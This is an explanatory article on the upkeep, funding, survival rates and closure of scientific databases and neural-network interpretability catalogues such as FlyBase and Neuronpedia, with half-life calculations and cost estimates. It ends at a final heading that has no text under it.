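# Maintaining, funding and closing research catalogues and scientific databases

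## What it takes to keep a research catalogue running

A research catalogue is an organised collection of findings or data that researchers can browse to look things up. Scientific databases are the most familiar kind; biologists use them to look up genes, proteins and chemicals. A newer kind, the interpretability catalogue, lists the parts inside a trained neural network and what each part appears to respond to. Both usually begin as research projects and then need money and labour for as long as anyone uses them, which may be decades. Some do not get this support. In *Disappearing repositories*, Strecker, Pampel and colleagues (2023) counted 191 closed repositories in one international registry of research data.

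### Looking up a gene and a neuron

A biologist who meets an unfamiliar gene name in a paper about fruit flies will usually look it up in FlyBase, a model organism database (a curated database about one much-studied species). For the gene *white*, FlyBase's *Gene* page (2026) gives a permanent identifier, FBgn0003996, the other names that authors have used for the gene, and a short summary. The gene encodes a transporter that carries pigments and other molecules. Flies with a mutation in it survive but have white eyes, and geneticists use a shortened version of the gene as a marker when they insert DNA into flies. FlyBase also links each variant of a gene to the traits it produces and to the paper that reported them, as *Exploring FlyBase Data Using QuickSearch* explains. The summary for *white* is marked as last reviewed on 21 March 2019, although it appears in a FlyBase release dated 18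 June 2026. For such a well-known gene, a seven-year gap doesn't necessarily mean that the summary has been neglected, but only someone who follows the literature could tell.

Checking a claim about a neural network can work in much the same way. A neural network consists of many small computing units called neurons, each of which produces an output, called its activation, for a given input. The numbers the network learns in training are its weights, and nobody can run the network again without them. In April 2020 the AI company OpenAI published Microscope, a catalogue of the neurons in a small set of image-recognition networks, with pictures that show what each neuron responds to. OpenAI's announcement gave the example of a researcher who claims that neuron 447 in layer 4c of a network called InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector in the layer before.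 Each of these neurons had its own web address, so a reader could open the three pages in seconds and see whether the pictures looked like cars, wheels and windows. The address also identified exactly which neuron the claim was about, which was useful when five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation. To confirm that the car neuron draws on the other two, the reader would also need the weights that connect them. *Is this what machines see when they dream?* (The Next Web, 2020) quotes Microscope's site as placing the primary value in "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparison.

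Newer catalogues often list features instead of neurons, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that appears to stand for something, such as a curve or a topic. To find features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split the model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Neuronpedia, an open-source catalogue that is still growing in 2026, offers a search across some 50 million features and similar items. An entry typically shows the passages of text that activate the feature most strongly, the words it makes more likely, and how often it is active. A feature's number identifies it only within the sparse autoencoder that produced it, so a feature entry depends on the autoencoder's weights as well as the model's. Researchers still catalogue neurons, however. *GLUScope*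 (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a new neuron catalogue and cites recent studies in which sparse autoencoders did not always beat simpler methods.

### The parts of a catalogue

A research catalogue's website depends on data, identifiers, software, a server and people, and any one of these can fail while the others still work. In *Who Will Keep Research Data Infrastructure Open and Running?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Jennifer Gibson and Kaitlin Thaney compare such a system to a laboratory building, which everyone expects to need an operating budget after the builders leave. They list storage, curation and quality control, conversion of old file formats, security updates and help for users among the yearly needs.

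The data, meaning the entries themselves, need storage that grows with the collection, at least one copy somewhere else, and conversion when a file format goes out of use. Neuronpedia holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and descriptions, which is too much for a casual user to back up. Data can be lost if there is only one copy, and they can also become outdated as the field advances, which is harder to notice.

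An identifier is the name that papers and other databases use to refer to an entry. In *Identifiers for the 21st century* (2017), McMurry, Juty and colleagues ask that it stay the same, lead to a working web page, and never be reassigned to a different entry. A number alone is not enough, because 9606 stands for a journal article in one database, a chemical in another and a species in a third. A persistent identifier also needs somebody to maintain a redirect from the permanent name to the current web address. If nobody updates the redirect when the address changes, citations stop working. A repository called BIIACS opened in 2008, was formally certified and promised in writing to keep its data permanently. It closed in 2018, and Strecker and colleagues found that its persistent identifiers no longer led anywhere. *A data citation roadmap for scholarly data repositories* (2019) requires the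 identifier and a description of the data to outlive the data, and recommends that repositories arrange for both to outlive the repository too. A reassigned identifier can do more damage than one that no longer works, since the reader gets no warning. McMurry and colleagues imagine a chemist who uses the wrong substance because an old number has been reassigned to a new chemical.

The software that searches a catalogue's data and displays its pages relies on libraries, browsers and operating systems that other people keep changing, so it needs maintenance every year just to keep working. Strecker and colleagues traced five of the 191 closures to ageing technology and two to hacking or other security incidents, but these counts are minimums because they could find no reason for 120 of the closures. A catalogue can also lose one function and keep the rest. FlyBase marks its own copy of BLAST,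 a standard tool for comparing DNA or protein sequences, as unavailable and sends users to the Alliance of Genome Resources, a joint project of several model organism databases. Code that only its author understands is another weakness. Neuronpedia's creator, Lin (2025), writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he put most major changes on hold for about two months to clean up and document the code before releasing it. He still named poor documentation and structure as the biggest risk.

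A catalogue's website runs on a server. Someone has to pay for storage, traffic and the domain name, and also for graphics processors if visitors can run a model on their own text, as they can on Neuronpedia. An unpaid bill can take the server offline overnight, but the server is the easiest part to replace if the data and software survive elsewhere. Gerstner and Schütze put GLUScope's website on GitHub and its data on Hugging Face, two companies that host public code and datasets for free. This removes most of the bill but makes the catalogue dependent on the companies' terms.

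People do all of this work, as well as the curation, which involves reading, checking, naming and linking entries. The University of Cambridge's *FlyBase* page lists four groups behind the database, at Harvard, Indiana University, the University of New Mexico and Cambridge itself. Their salaries must be paid every year. If curators leave because of a gap in funding, the website looks the same at first, but the damage is hard to repair because they take with them their knowledge of the reasons for thousands of small decisions.

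### Curated and computed entries

How much a catalogue loses when its staff leave depends on where its entries come from. People write curated entries from the literature. The curators of UniProt, a protein database, read or assess 50,000 to 70,000 papers a year and fully curate about 8,000 of them, according to *Funding knowledgebases* (Gabella, Durinx and Appel, 2018). FlyBase's curators list the genes that take part in a signalling pathway and show how many papers give direct experimental evidence for each gene's role. The count helps readers tell a well-documented component from a newly proposed one, according to *FlyBase* (Gramates, Agapite and colleagues, 2022). Somebody has to decide which experiments qualify for each count. Where nobody has done the reading, the entry is incomplete. FlyBase's *Gene* page for *enhancer of white-eosin* has a name and an identifier but no function terms,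 and an invitation to contribute a summary appears where the summary would be.

Some catalogues use a program to generate their entries. For GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze ran an openly published language model, OLMo-7B, over 45,734 texts and recorded which passages activated each neuron most strongly. They published the texts, activation records, code and website separately. The website has pages for only a few neurons, but anyone can generate more from the records without running the model again. Someone else could rebuild the website if it vanished, but only while the model weights, the input texts, the code and the libraries it calls all survive. A catalogue of features also needs the autoencoder's weights. Somebody also has to pay for the computing. OpenAI wrote in its Microscope announcement that visualising neural networks systematically could take hundreds of hours of graphics-processor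 time.

Many catalogues hold both sorts of entry, and some entries are hard to classify. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-4 to write explanations of neurons. A program produced these labels, but reproducing them would take the same version of GPT-4, which outsiders could reach only through OpenAI's service. A newer model would write different labels, perhaps better ones, that would not match those cited in earlier papers. Neuronpedia once collected explanations that no program can reproduce, by running an online game in which players proposed them. Lin reports more than 10,000 submissions, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

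The division of work between software and curators may well change. In 2018 Gabella and colleagues judged that software could help to find relevant papers but could not extract and compare findings as accurately as a curator. Language models have improved so much since then that this judgement needs to be tested again. *Model organism databases* (2016) argues that automated annotation depends on a high-quality reference set from which a program can transfer labels. A language model that reads the papers directly depends less on such transfers, but whoever runs it still needs trusted entries to check its output against.

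### From maintained to lost

A catalogue is maintained while somebody updates its entries and repairs its faults. It is frozen when it is still online but nobody updates it. It is closed when its published address no longer leads to it, though a copy may survive elsewhere. It is lost if no usable copy survives.

A gene database that stops being updated gets worse every month, because new papers correct and extend what it holds. A catalogue of InceptionV1's neurons stays accurate without updates because the neurons never change, but it becomes less useful as fewer people study that model. Gerstner and Schütze complain that nobody has extended Neuroscope, a neuron catalogue from 2022, to newer models.

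Strecker and colleagues found that 84 of the 191 closed repositories had named another repository to take over their data. Twenty-three left some limited access in place, such as a plain file server with no search. (The study counts a repository as closed once it has announced its end, so a few of these would count as frozen in the terms used here.) For 90 repositories, they found neither a successor nor any remaining access. The study relied on public web pages, so some of that data may still be stored somewhere, but a reader who follows a citation will not find it.

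A planned closure can go well. When the US National Library of Medicine reorganised its toxicology databases in 2019, it announced the moves beforehand, transferred the chemical records to PubChem, a large database of chemicals, and kept a page online listing where everything went. But the new host then has to maintain the data. In three cases the repository that had taken over the data later closed as well, and in one of them the data could not be traced any further. A database recorded as closed can also return. TreeBASE came back after an unannounced absence, although the registry had already recorded an end date for it.

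### Funder, maintainer and host

A catalogue needs a funder to pay for it, a maintainer to keep it usable, and a host to run the machines that hold its files. One organisation can fill all three roles, as OpenAI did with Microscope, but then a single change in its priorities can affect funding, maintenance and hosting at once. Two researchers in Munich maintain GLUScope, while GitHub and Hugging Face host its files. Neuronpedia has many funders, including Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI company Anthropic.

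The division of roles matters because one can fail while the others continue. FlyBase's website stayed online when its Cambridge curators lost their US funding, so checking the host would not have revealed the problem. Funding cuts are not always the cause. Strecker and colleagues found reasons for 71 repository closures, of which 37 followed a reorganisation at the parent institution or the completion of the repository's mission, and 27 followed a funding cut.

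### Why upkeep is hard to fund

Most catalogues are free to use, which creates a free-rider problem. A laboratory can use every entry in FlyBase whether or not it contributes money, so it loses nothing by declining as long as others pay. Each laboratory can sensibly decline, but if they all do, the catalogue has no money. FlyBase now asks laboratories for a voluntary $250 a year per fly researcher, or $2,000 for a group of eight, and warns that the database will freeze without such contributions.

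A catalogue could instead restrict access to those who pay. *Model organism databases* describes the drawbacks from the standpoint of people who run such databases and would rather keep them open. PomBase, the database for fission yeast, has five times as many monthly visitors as there are fission yeast researchers. Most of its visitors presumably work on something else and use it occasionally, and many of them might stop using it rather than subscribe. Funders would often still pay through grants to the laboratories that subscribed, with added administrative costs.

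Public and charitable grants could get round the free-rider problem, since a funder can pay on behalf of everyone. In practice, most of the money goes to the users. Gibson and Thaney, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, distinguish direct support, which goes to a repository, from adjacent support, which goes to researchers whose projects rely on it. A scientist can win a grant for work that depends entirely on a repository, and the repository receives none of it while its workload grows. Even the money that reaches open infrastructure mostly pays for something new. A 2025 survey they cite found that 65% of total funding went to research and development. Gibson and Thaney have both spent years building and running such services, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the mechanism they describe does not depend on the exact percentage.

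Research grants typically last three to five years, and at each renewal an established database competes with new projects before reviewers who reward innovation. *Sustainable funding for biocuration* (2016) describes this problem from the perspective of the plant database TAIR. Gabella and colleagues add that databases respond by promising new features, each of which raises the cost of upkeep. Funders have a reason to set fixed terms, since a renewal makes someone ask whether a catalogue is still worth its cost. But reviewers who score for novelty aren't answering that question, and they will give a low score to a database that offers nothing new, however many laboratories depend on it.

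## Estimating how long a catalogue will last

Anyone who starts a catalogue has to estimate how long it will run, because the budget, the choice of host and the plan for closing it all depend on the answer. Founders' promises are a poor guide, as the closure of BIIACS showed, and the record of earlier databases is more useful. Biologists have put databases online since the early 1990s, and several teams have checked which of them still work. Interpretability catalogues are too few and too new to have meaningful survival rates of their own, so their planners have to start with biology's figures and adjust them.

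### Counts of databases

Attwood, Agit and Ellis (2015), writing in EMBnet.journal, examined what happened to 326 public biological databases from a list called DBcat between 1997 and 2015. By the end, more than 60% were dead and a further 14% were frozen, which left about a quarter working and maintained. According to *Beyond blast*, a review of online tools for microbiologists, a database counted as dead if its server did not respond, or if its search or another major function no longer worked.

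Imker (2018), in *25 Years of Molecular Biology Databases*, used a much larger sample and a more lenient test. Imker identified 1,727 databases in the 1991 to 2016 issues that *Nucleic Acids Research* devotes each year to new and updated databases. Between December 2016 and February 2017, Imker tried the published web addresses by hand and counted a database as available if any of its addresses still led to it. A page showing a closure notice, a university's home page or an online shop did not count. Among databases that debuted in 2001 or later, availability fell by about 3.8 percentage points with each year of age. Among those that debuted between 1991 and 2001, availability did not decline steadily with age. On average, 39.5% of this older group were still available, 105 databases in all.

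*NAR db status Version 2 and miRNAverse* (Friedrichs and Königs, 2025) gives a more recent count of largely the same population, from a registry whose two curators check each database by hand about three times a year. In January 2025 the registry held 2,082 databases, of which 1,349 were available and 587 were unavailable, up from 466 unavailable in 2023. Most of the rest were waiting for another check. Almost half of the databases first published between 2002 and 2011 were unavailable, compared with fewer than ten from each year between 2018 and 2023. Only about a third of the databases in the registry had been updated in the previous three years, so many of the available ones are effectively frozen.

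The figures from another journal, *Database*, are similar. Of 518 databases that first appeared there between 2009 and 2016, 35% were inaccessible in 2020.

Repositories, which mostly hold papers and datasets that other people deposit, also disappear. Macgregor and Davidson (2026), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion*, tested the addresses of 3,751 European repositories in June 2025 and got errors from 824 (22%). In 751 of these cases the domain name no longer existed. Errors were more common among repositories that serve a single discipline (33%) than among institutional ones (20%). About 44% of the repositories had no working machine interface, which other computers use to collect a repository's records. Strecker and colleagues had found that only 6.2% of the data repositories in their registry had closed, but they relied on closures that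 the registry had recorded. Macgregor and Davidson tried every address and added a directory from 2006 to catch repositories missing from newer lists. The 22% overstates how much content has been lost, because it includes some "zombies", repositories that came back at a new address without redirecting visitors from the old one.

### Dead links and half-working websites

Other researchers started from the web addresses printed in papers, which gives larger samples but less information about each resource. *URL decay in MEDLINE* (Wren, 2008) followed up a 2003 study of the addresses in MEDLINE, the main US index of biomedical papers, with new checks in 2004, 2005 and 2007. The rate of loss had not changed significantly. Decay had affected 5% of the addresses cited more than twice, compared with 20% of those cited once or twice. *An update on Uniform Resource Locator (URL) decay in MEDLINE abstracts*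 (Ducut, Liu and Fontelo, 2008) reports that 81% of the addresses tried over 30 days could be reached. *Trends in the production of scientific data analysis resources* (Hennessey, Georgescu and Wren, 2014) reports that 74.2% of 23,820 addresses published between 1996 and 2013 could be reached. The 2014 test was lenient, because an address passed if it answered at least three of 30 queries over ten days.

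These percentages cannot be read as lifetimes. Hennessey and colleagues acknowledge that the total depends heavily on how many of the addresses are recent. An address can also stop working while the resource remains available elsewhere. Wren searched Google for 30 of the lost websites and found 11 at new addresses.

The opposite error, counting a broken resource as alive, shows up in studies of web services. These are websites that run a computation for the visitor, such as comparing two protein sequences. In *Persistence and Availability of Web Services in Computational Biology*, Schultheiss, Munch and colleagues (2011) checked 927 services that *Nucleic Acids Research* had published between 2003 and 2009. They found 72% at the published address and only 9% gone altogether, but they could confirm that a service worked in only 45% of cases. 13% had definitely stopped working, and many of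 the others offered no way to tell. A catalogue whose front page loads but whose search fails would pass most of the tests described so far, though not the one that Attwood and colleagues used.

A single visit can also mislead, because many services are reachable only some of the time. *On the lifetime of bioinformatics web services* (Kern, Fehlmann and Keller, 2020) reports tests of 2,396 services over 133 days, in which 31% were always reachable, 20.6% never and 48.4% sometimes. The typical outage lasted one day. About 90% of the services published in 2019 and 2020 were reachable, compared with about half of those from 2010, and Kern and colleagues summarise this as a half-life of ten years. *A snapshot of 3649 Web-based services published between 1994 and 2017* (Ősz, Pongor and colleagues, 2017) gives almost the same half-life, 10.39 years, from a sample in which 69% of the services were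 active.

### From a survival count to a half-life

The simplest way to turn a count into a forecast is to assume that every database runs the same risk of dying each year, whatever its age. If r is the yearly risk, the share S still alive after t years is

S(t) = (1 − r)^t

Attwood and colleagues found more than 60% dead after 18 years, so take 40% as the share that survived. Then (1 − r)^18 = 0.40. The eighteenth root of 0.40 is 0.950, which makes r about 0.05: one surviving database in twenty dies each year. The half-life h, the time by which half of them have gone, is

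h = t × ln 2 ÷ (−ln S(t)) = 18 × 0.693 ÷ 0.916 ≈ 13.6 years

Ősz and colleagues used the same formula for their web services. The true share of dead databases was somewhat above 60%, so 13.6 years is an upper limit.

Counting the frozen databases as lost lowers the surviving share to 26%, raises the yearly risk to about 7.2%, and cuts the half-life to 9.3 years. The right estimate depends on how much being frozen reduces a catalogue's usefulness. Nine years is the better planning figure for a gene database, while the longer figure suits a catalogue of the neurons in one fixed network.

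The same arithmetic applies to the other counts. Friedrichs and Königs report that 95 of the 179 databases first published in 2007 were still available. The databases in *Database* were four to eleven years old in 2020, so the calculation below uses the midpoint.

| Evidence | Share surviving | Years | Yearly loss | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attwood and colleagues, frozen counted as alive | 40% | 18 | 5.0% | 13.6 years |
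| Attwood and colleagues, frozen counted as lost | 26% | 18 | 7.2% | 9.3 years |
| Friedrichs and Königs, first published in 2007 | 53% | about 18 | 3.5% | about 20 years |
| New databases in *Database*, 2009–2016 | 65% | about 7.5 | 5.6% | about 12 years |
| Kern and colleagues, web services from 2010 | about 50% | about 10 | 6.7% | about 10 years |

The 2007 group looks healthiest, but there are reasons to discount it a little. A database counted if it was available, whether or not it was still updated. The *Nucleic Acids Research* database issue is also selective, and its editors warned in 2009 that they would not accept further papers from senior authors whose databases were neglected. Most new catalogues will not have gone through that kind of selection.

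For planning, the chance of reaching a given age is more useful than the half-life. At a 5% yearly risk of closure, 77% of databases last five years, 60% last ten and 36% last twenty. At 7.2%, the figures are 69%, 47% and 22%. If databases closed only when a five-year grant came up for renewal, a 5% yearly risk would mean losing about 23% of them at each renewal.

### Why the risk may not be constant

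The risk of closure seems to start low and then jump. Ősz and colleagues found more than 95% of services running in their first two years but only 84% in the third. *Nucleic Acids Research* and *Bioinformatics*, which together published more than half of the services, required authors to keep a service running for two years after publication. The timing suggests that some authors stopped when the obligation ended, although grants and student contracts also run out around then. The two-year requirement also makes the 10.39-year half-life less reliable than its precision suggests, because Ősz and colleagues calculated it from services published in the previous five years, and the protected period is a large part of that record. Kern and colleagues' figure of ten years is better evidence because it came from services that were already ten years old.

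Averages also hide differences between databases. Suppose that half of all new databases are fragile, with a 15% risk of dying each year, and the other half are robust, with a 1.5% risk. After 18 years about 41% of the whole group survives, close to the 40% expected under a constant 5% risk. Under that constant risk, an 18-year-old database has a 40% chance of lasting another 18 years. In the mixed group the chance is about 72%, because nearly all the fragile databases have died and 93% of the survivors are robust. The average risk among survivors falls as fragile databases drop out, even though no individual database becomes safer.

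Imker's levelling-off after about 15 years looks like this second pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. A constant 5% annual risk would produce an average close to Imker's 39.5%, since it would leave about 46% of databases alive after 15 years and 28% after 25. The evidence for levelling-off is instead the lack of a steady decline from one debut year to the next, in a group of fewer than 300 databases where availability varied considerably. By March 2018, a little over a year after the first check, five of the 105 long-lived databases had addresses that no longer worked and one had formally closed. Six more had broken functions or carried notices against using them, though some of those faults may have existed earlier. The six clear losses alone are almost 6% in about a year, so these databases had not become noticeably safer with age.

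Imker suggests two explanations for the plateau. The community may be able to sustain a growing number of old databases, or it may be able to support only about 100 and have to drop an established one whenever a newer one secures long-term support. The journal was adding about 104 new databases a year. If the second explanation is right, a catalogue's chances depend on how many others are competing for the same money, and survival rates from the 1990s overstate the chances of any catalogue that starts now.

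The 18-year count is also biased. DBcat listed databases that already existed in 1997, and some of them must have been running for years. The sample leaves out any that had already closed after a short run. If databases are more likely to close in their early years, new ones will close at a higher rate than the 326 did.

The formula also treats database failures as independent, but databases that share a funder can fail together. Among 67 long-lived databases whose articles record their support, 29 acknowledged the US National Institutes of Health, far more than any other funder. A half-life of 13.6 years does not measure the chance that one budget decision affects several of them in the same year, which matters a great deal to a laboratory that uses them all.

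### What survivors have in common

Databases and web services that stay online have more citations on average than those that disappear. Imker ranked databases by how many citations their articles had received compared with others in the same issue, and found that 80% of the top quarter were still available, against 61% of the third quarter and 44% of the bottom quarter. Among web services from 2010 to 2012, Kern and colleagues found that those they could reach at least once had about five times as many citations on average as those they could never reach. Seventy services with fewer than ten citations were still up, while only four with more than 100 had vanished. So a well-cited resource rarely disappears, but many with few citations last, perhaps because they are cheap to run or because one person cares about them.

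Popular resources may attract upkeep, but upkeep may also increase citations, since nobody can use or cite a tool that no longer loads. Kern and colleagues leave open which way the influence runs. Song and Kurgan (2023), in *Availability of web servers significantly boosts citations rates of bioinformatics methods*, argue for the second effect in tools that predict features of proteins. Both effects probably occur. The distinction matters little for a new catalogue, which has hardly any citations yet. Imker warns funders not to judge a database by its citations in the first few years, when many databases need their second grant.

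Resources with larger teams are slightly more likely to stay accessible. In the sample of Hennessey and colleagues, papers about resources that were still accessible had 4.88 authors on average, against 4.33 for the others. After allowing for age, each additional author lowered the odds of decay by about 2%, while each additional year of age raised them by about 31%, so it would take eleven more authors to offset one more year. Hennessey and colleagues suggest that a bigger team has more members who use the resource themselves, and more people to contact when it breaks.

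Some technical choices are also associated with shorter lifespans. Kern and colleagues could reach about 74% of their whole sample on an average day. They could reach only 31 of the 68 services (46%) whose papers gave a numerical address instead of a domain name, and 20 of the 37 (54%) that ran from a personal directory on a university computer. A personal directory often disappears with its owner's account, and in bioinformatics the owner usually leaves. Of the authors who answered Schultheiss and colleagues, 78% said that only students and researchers without permanent posts had built their service.

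The 67 long-lived databases give some idea of who supports databases that last. All of them had published an update at least five years after their debut, and 63 named their funders. Government bodies alone funded 34 of those 63, and only four received no government money. Most had more than one funder, but 24 depended on a single one. Responsibility for running the databases was more scattered. Twenty-eight universities operated 27 of them (two were shared between universities), and no university ran more than two. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory, the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics and the US National Institutes of Health ran 16 between them.

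These numbers cover only databases that survived. If 54% of the databases that did not survive had also relied entirely on government money, a planner could not use the survivors' 54% to judge which funding helps a database last. The funding statements also don't give amounts, so a small fellowship counts the same as a grant that pays every salary.

### Does institutional backing keep databases alive?

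Attwood and colleagues found that most surviving databases were important to their institution's main work and had core institutional support (money from the institution's regular budget). They advise against creating databases outside such institutions. This advice follows if the support kept the databases alive. But an institution may support a database because it is already valuable, and that database might have found money elsewhere. In support of this second view, the Digital Curation Centre, a British centre for research data management, quotes Michael Galperin, who co-wrote editorials for the *Nucleic Acids Research* database issue. His impression was that databases with useful content usually survive, changing funder or host if necessary.

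Backing from an institution built to run databases appears to make little difference to whether its tools, minor and famous alike, stay active, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a benefit. Ősz and colleagues identified 121 tools at three of the largest centres, the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, the European Bioinformatics Institute and the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics. Of these, 70.3% were active, compared with 69.1% of the tools published elsewhere. With only 121 tools, chance alone could shift the centres' figure by about eight points either way. The comparison also takes no account of age, and a large centre may deliberately retire a tool once it has a better one, rather than neglect it.

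Hennessey and colleagues concluded that persistence does not seem to depend on infrastructure or expertise. Their data support the conclusion about expertise, since senior authors who had published several resources kept 74% of them accessible, the same share as authors who had published only one. On infrastructure, they showed only that resources come from a much wider range of institutions than biomedical papers do, which doesn't establish how long the resources last. They left to future work whether resources from elite institutions are more stable.

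Other findings link institutional backing to longer survival. Wren reported that addresses published by organisations were more stable. Among the 518 databases in *Database*, those from institutions with a larger scientific output were more likely to survive, and Macgregor and Davidson found fewer dead repositories among institutional than disciplinary ones. None of these comparisons separates the effect of backing from the quality of what was backed. Productive institutions, for example, also employ strong researchers, who might well build better databases.

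In the closest thing to an experiment, a small one, Kern and colleagues e-mailed the authors behind 47 services from 2019 and 2020 that had not worked at any time in a two-week period, asking them to restore access. Fourteen services were back within a day, and about half came back eventually. Every author got an e-mail, so there was no comparison group, and some services might have returned anyway, but the replies came so quickly that this probably doesn't explain most of the recoveries. These authors needed somebody to notice the fault and tell them, and nobody gave them money or a new host. Such a reminder works only while the author still has the job, the password and the server, which is much more likely one year after publication than ten.

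This suggests that a large organisation may help a catalogue last because it can still have someone to answer e-mail after the founder has left, even if it is no better than a small laboratory at preventing faults. A proper test would follow databases that lost their backing for reasons unrelated to their quality and compare them with similar ones that kept it. A funder that cancels a whole group of grants at once unintentionally makes this comparison possible.

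For now, a planner can begin with the base rate and adjust for known weaknesses. An interpretability catalogue that two researchers on temporary contracts run from a public website is more like the web services in these studies than a national database, so a half-life of ten years is a reasonable starting estimate. That gives it a 71% chance of being online after five years. If both researchers will leave within three years and nobody else has the passwords, the estimate should be much lower.

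## Budgeting for yearly upkeep

A catalogue with a ten-year half-life needs a budget for each of those years. The first year is a poor guide to the rest because it includes the cost of building the catalogue. FlyBase and Neuronpedia are useful cases for estimating upkeep costs. Curators write much of FlyBase and programs compute nearly all of Neuronpedia, but most of the money in both budgets goes to people.

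### FlyBase, a curated database

According to the National Institutes of Health grant record, FlyBase's main US grant was worth $2,127,948 in fiscal 2024. It supplied about 90% of the database's funding and covered the website, its server and the salaries of about 16 people, as The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations* reported after the US government cancelled it in 2025. If every dollar had gone on staff, the average post would have cost

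$2,127,948 ÷ 16 ≈ $133,000

This figure is a ceiling that also has to cover pensions, insurance and any university overhead, so the average salary must have been well below it. It is also per person rather than per full-time post, and four of FlyBase's eight employees at Harvard were part-time. If those four worked half the week and everyone else worked full-time, the grant paid for the equivalent of 14 full-time posts at no more than $152,000 each.

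The grant record doesn't separate salaries from machines, but the machines' share is very unlikely to be large. If the server cost $60,000 a year, the most that Neuronpedia's founder allowed for servers and databases in an early budget, it would take less than 3% of the grant and leave $129,000 per post. Staff costs would be less than half of the grant only if the average post cost under $66,500, including all benefits and overheads, and the machines cost more than a million dollars.

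Cutting such a budget therefore means cutting staff. The award was $3,335,768 in fiscal 2020, according to the grant record, and fell by 36% in four years, before adjusting for inflation. The difference would have paid for nine posts at the 2024 ceiling, and savings on servers could not have covered it.

FlyBase could stop curating and keep its existing data, but this would still cost money. The emergency plan in 2025 was to keep two or three full-time employees to move the data into a shared system. At the same ceiling of about $133,000 per employee, they would cost $266,000 to $399,000 a year, or an eighth to a fifth of the grant.

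A single year's budget also doesn't show the cost of replacing old software. TAIR, the plant database, moved its machines to Amazon's cloud in 2015 but left the underlying software alone. *Recent major changes to TAIR* (Reiser, Proia and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard that software became to maintain as the people who knew it left. The TAIR team began a rewrite in January 2022 and released it in May 2024. A similar job that took two engineers 29 months would cost about $640,000 at FlyBase's cost per post. Spread over the 20 years that TAIR's old system lasted, that is $32,000 a year, which few grant budgets include.

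### Neuronpedia, a computed catalogue

The first cost of a computed catalogue is running the model to produce the entries, which the maintainer pays for once per model. OpenAI mentioned "hundreds" of hours for image networks, and 500 hours would cost $1,500 at an assumed $3 an hour for a graphics processor. Neuronpedia's jobs are much bigger. Decode Research, the organisation behind it, sought a separate grant to generate 40 million feature pages and their explanations for Google's Gemma models. Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* says the money is entirely for computing. It is sensible to keep such a job out of the running budget, because a maintainer can postpone a new model without harming the entries already online.

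Automatic explanations used to be the expensive part of running Neuronpedia. In 2023 Lin wrote that scoring one explanation cost about $0.24. For each score, a language model used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a text, and these predictions were then compared with the real activations. Lin was paying for the scoring himself, so he limited players of Neuronpedia's game to three new explanations a day, and later to ten.

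Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced cheaper ways to test explanations of features. In one test, called fuzzing, a program marks certain words in a passage and a language model judges whether they fit the explanation. Fuzzing with an open model, Llama 70b, cost $676 per 100,000 features, or less than a cent each. In a small sample of 81 explanations, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, compared with 0.60 for the older method.

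Writing an explanation costs even less than scoring one. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports a cost of $0.0002 for a label that a small model, GPT-4o mini, writes in one attempt. A program that tests the label against real activations and revises it four times costs $0.0061 per feature. The paper projects $0.124 per feature with a frontier model, GPT-5.4, but this is probably too low, because its projection for GPT-4o mini is less than a third of the measured cost. The same correction would raise the GPT-5.4 figure to about $0.40.

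For 50 million features, one-shot labels would cost about $10,000 and tested labels about $305,000. At Lin's 2023 price, scoring one explanation for each feature would have cost $12 million. Costs still depend heavily on the choice of model and the amount of scoring. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates that describing one set of features costs $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with the larger GPT-4o. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on only 540 features, $45 of it on scoring. Some labelling costs also recur, because better models make old labels look poor. Neuronpedia announced in its *Fall update* that it had regenerated many of its Gemma labels with a newer method.

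Storage is cheap by comparison. At an assumed $25 per terabyte per month, roughly what large cloud companies have charged in recent years, five terabytes cost $1,500 a year, or $3,000 with a second copy. A database that answers searches quickly needs faster disks, which cost several times more. Sending data out can also cost more than storing it. At an assumed $0.09 per gigabyte, one complete download costs $450, so seven in a year would cost more than storing both copies.

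Live inference, which lets visitors run a model on their own text, needs a machine that is always on. One graphics processor at $3 an hour costs about $26,000 a year, and larger models need several. Live inference also causes many of the problems. Lin reported that while he was asleep, an anonymous visitor ran many searches at once, which triggered a software bug and hung the inference server.

The remaining cost is engineers. In *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, on Manifund, Lin requested $250,000 to run Neuronpedia for a year. He allowed $90,000 for taxes, $5,000 to $7,000 a month for living costs, $3,000 a month for contractors and other help, and $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases. Taxes and living costs are effectively the founder's pay, so people, including contractors, accounted for about 80% of the budget.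 The table combines his staff costs with the estimates above.

| Item | One-off cost | Yearly cost | What stops without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing entries, 500 processor hours | $1,500 | | New models |
| One-shot labels for 50 million features | $10,000 | | New or better labels |
| Storage, five terabytes in two copies | | $3,000 | The record itself |
| Live inference on one processor | | $26,000 | Tests on visitors' own text |
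| Founder and contractors | | $186,000–$210,000 | Repairs, new features, help for users |

The yearly total is $215,000 to $239,000, and labour accounts for about 87% of it. Even this understates the labour, because Lin was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the coding, design and repairs himself. Hiring staff for the same hours would require nearly two full-time posts. He called $250,000 close to the minimum and said $500,000 would be better.

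If money runs short, a catalogue can cut live inference first, because every stored entry survives and anyone with the model weights can run the model elsewhere. It can also postpone new labels, but it should keep old ones after a refresh because papers may cite them. It can cut search and the website next if a complete export remains. The catalogue still needs storage, a domain name or redirect, and someone to spend a few days a year renewing accounts and checking the copies. Keeping this frozen record might cost a few thousand dollars a year, which is small enough for a university library to absorb.

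### Traffic from AI scrapers

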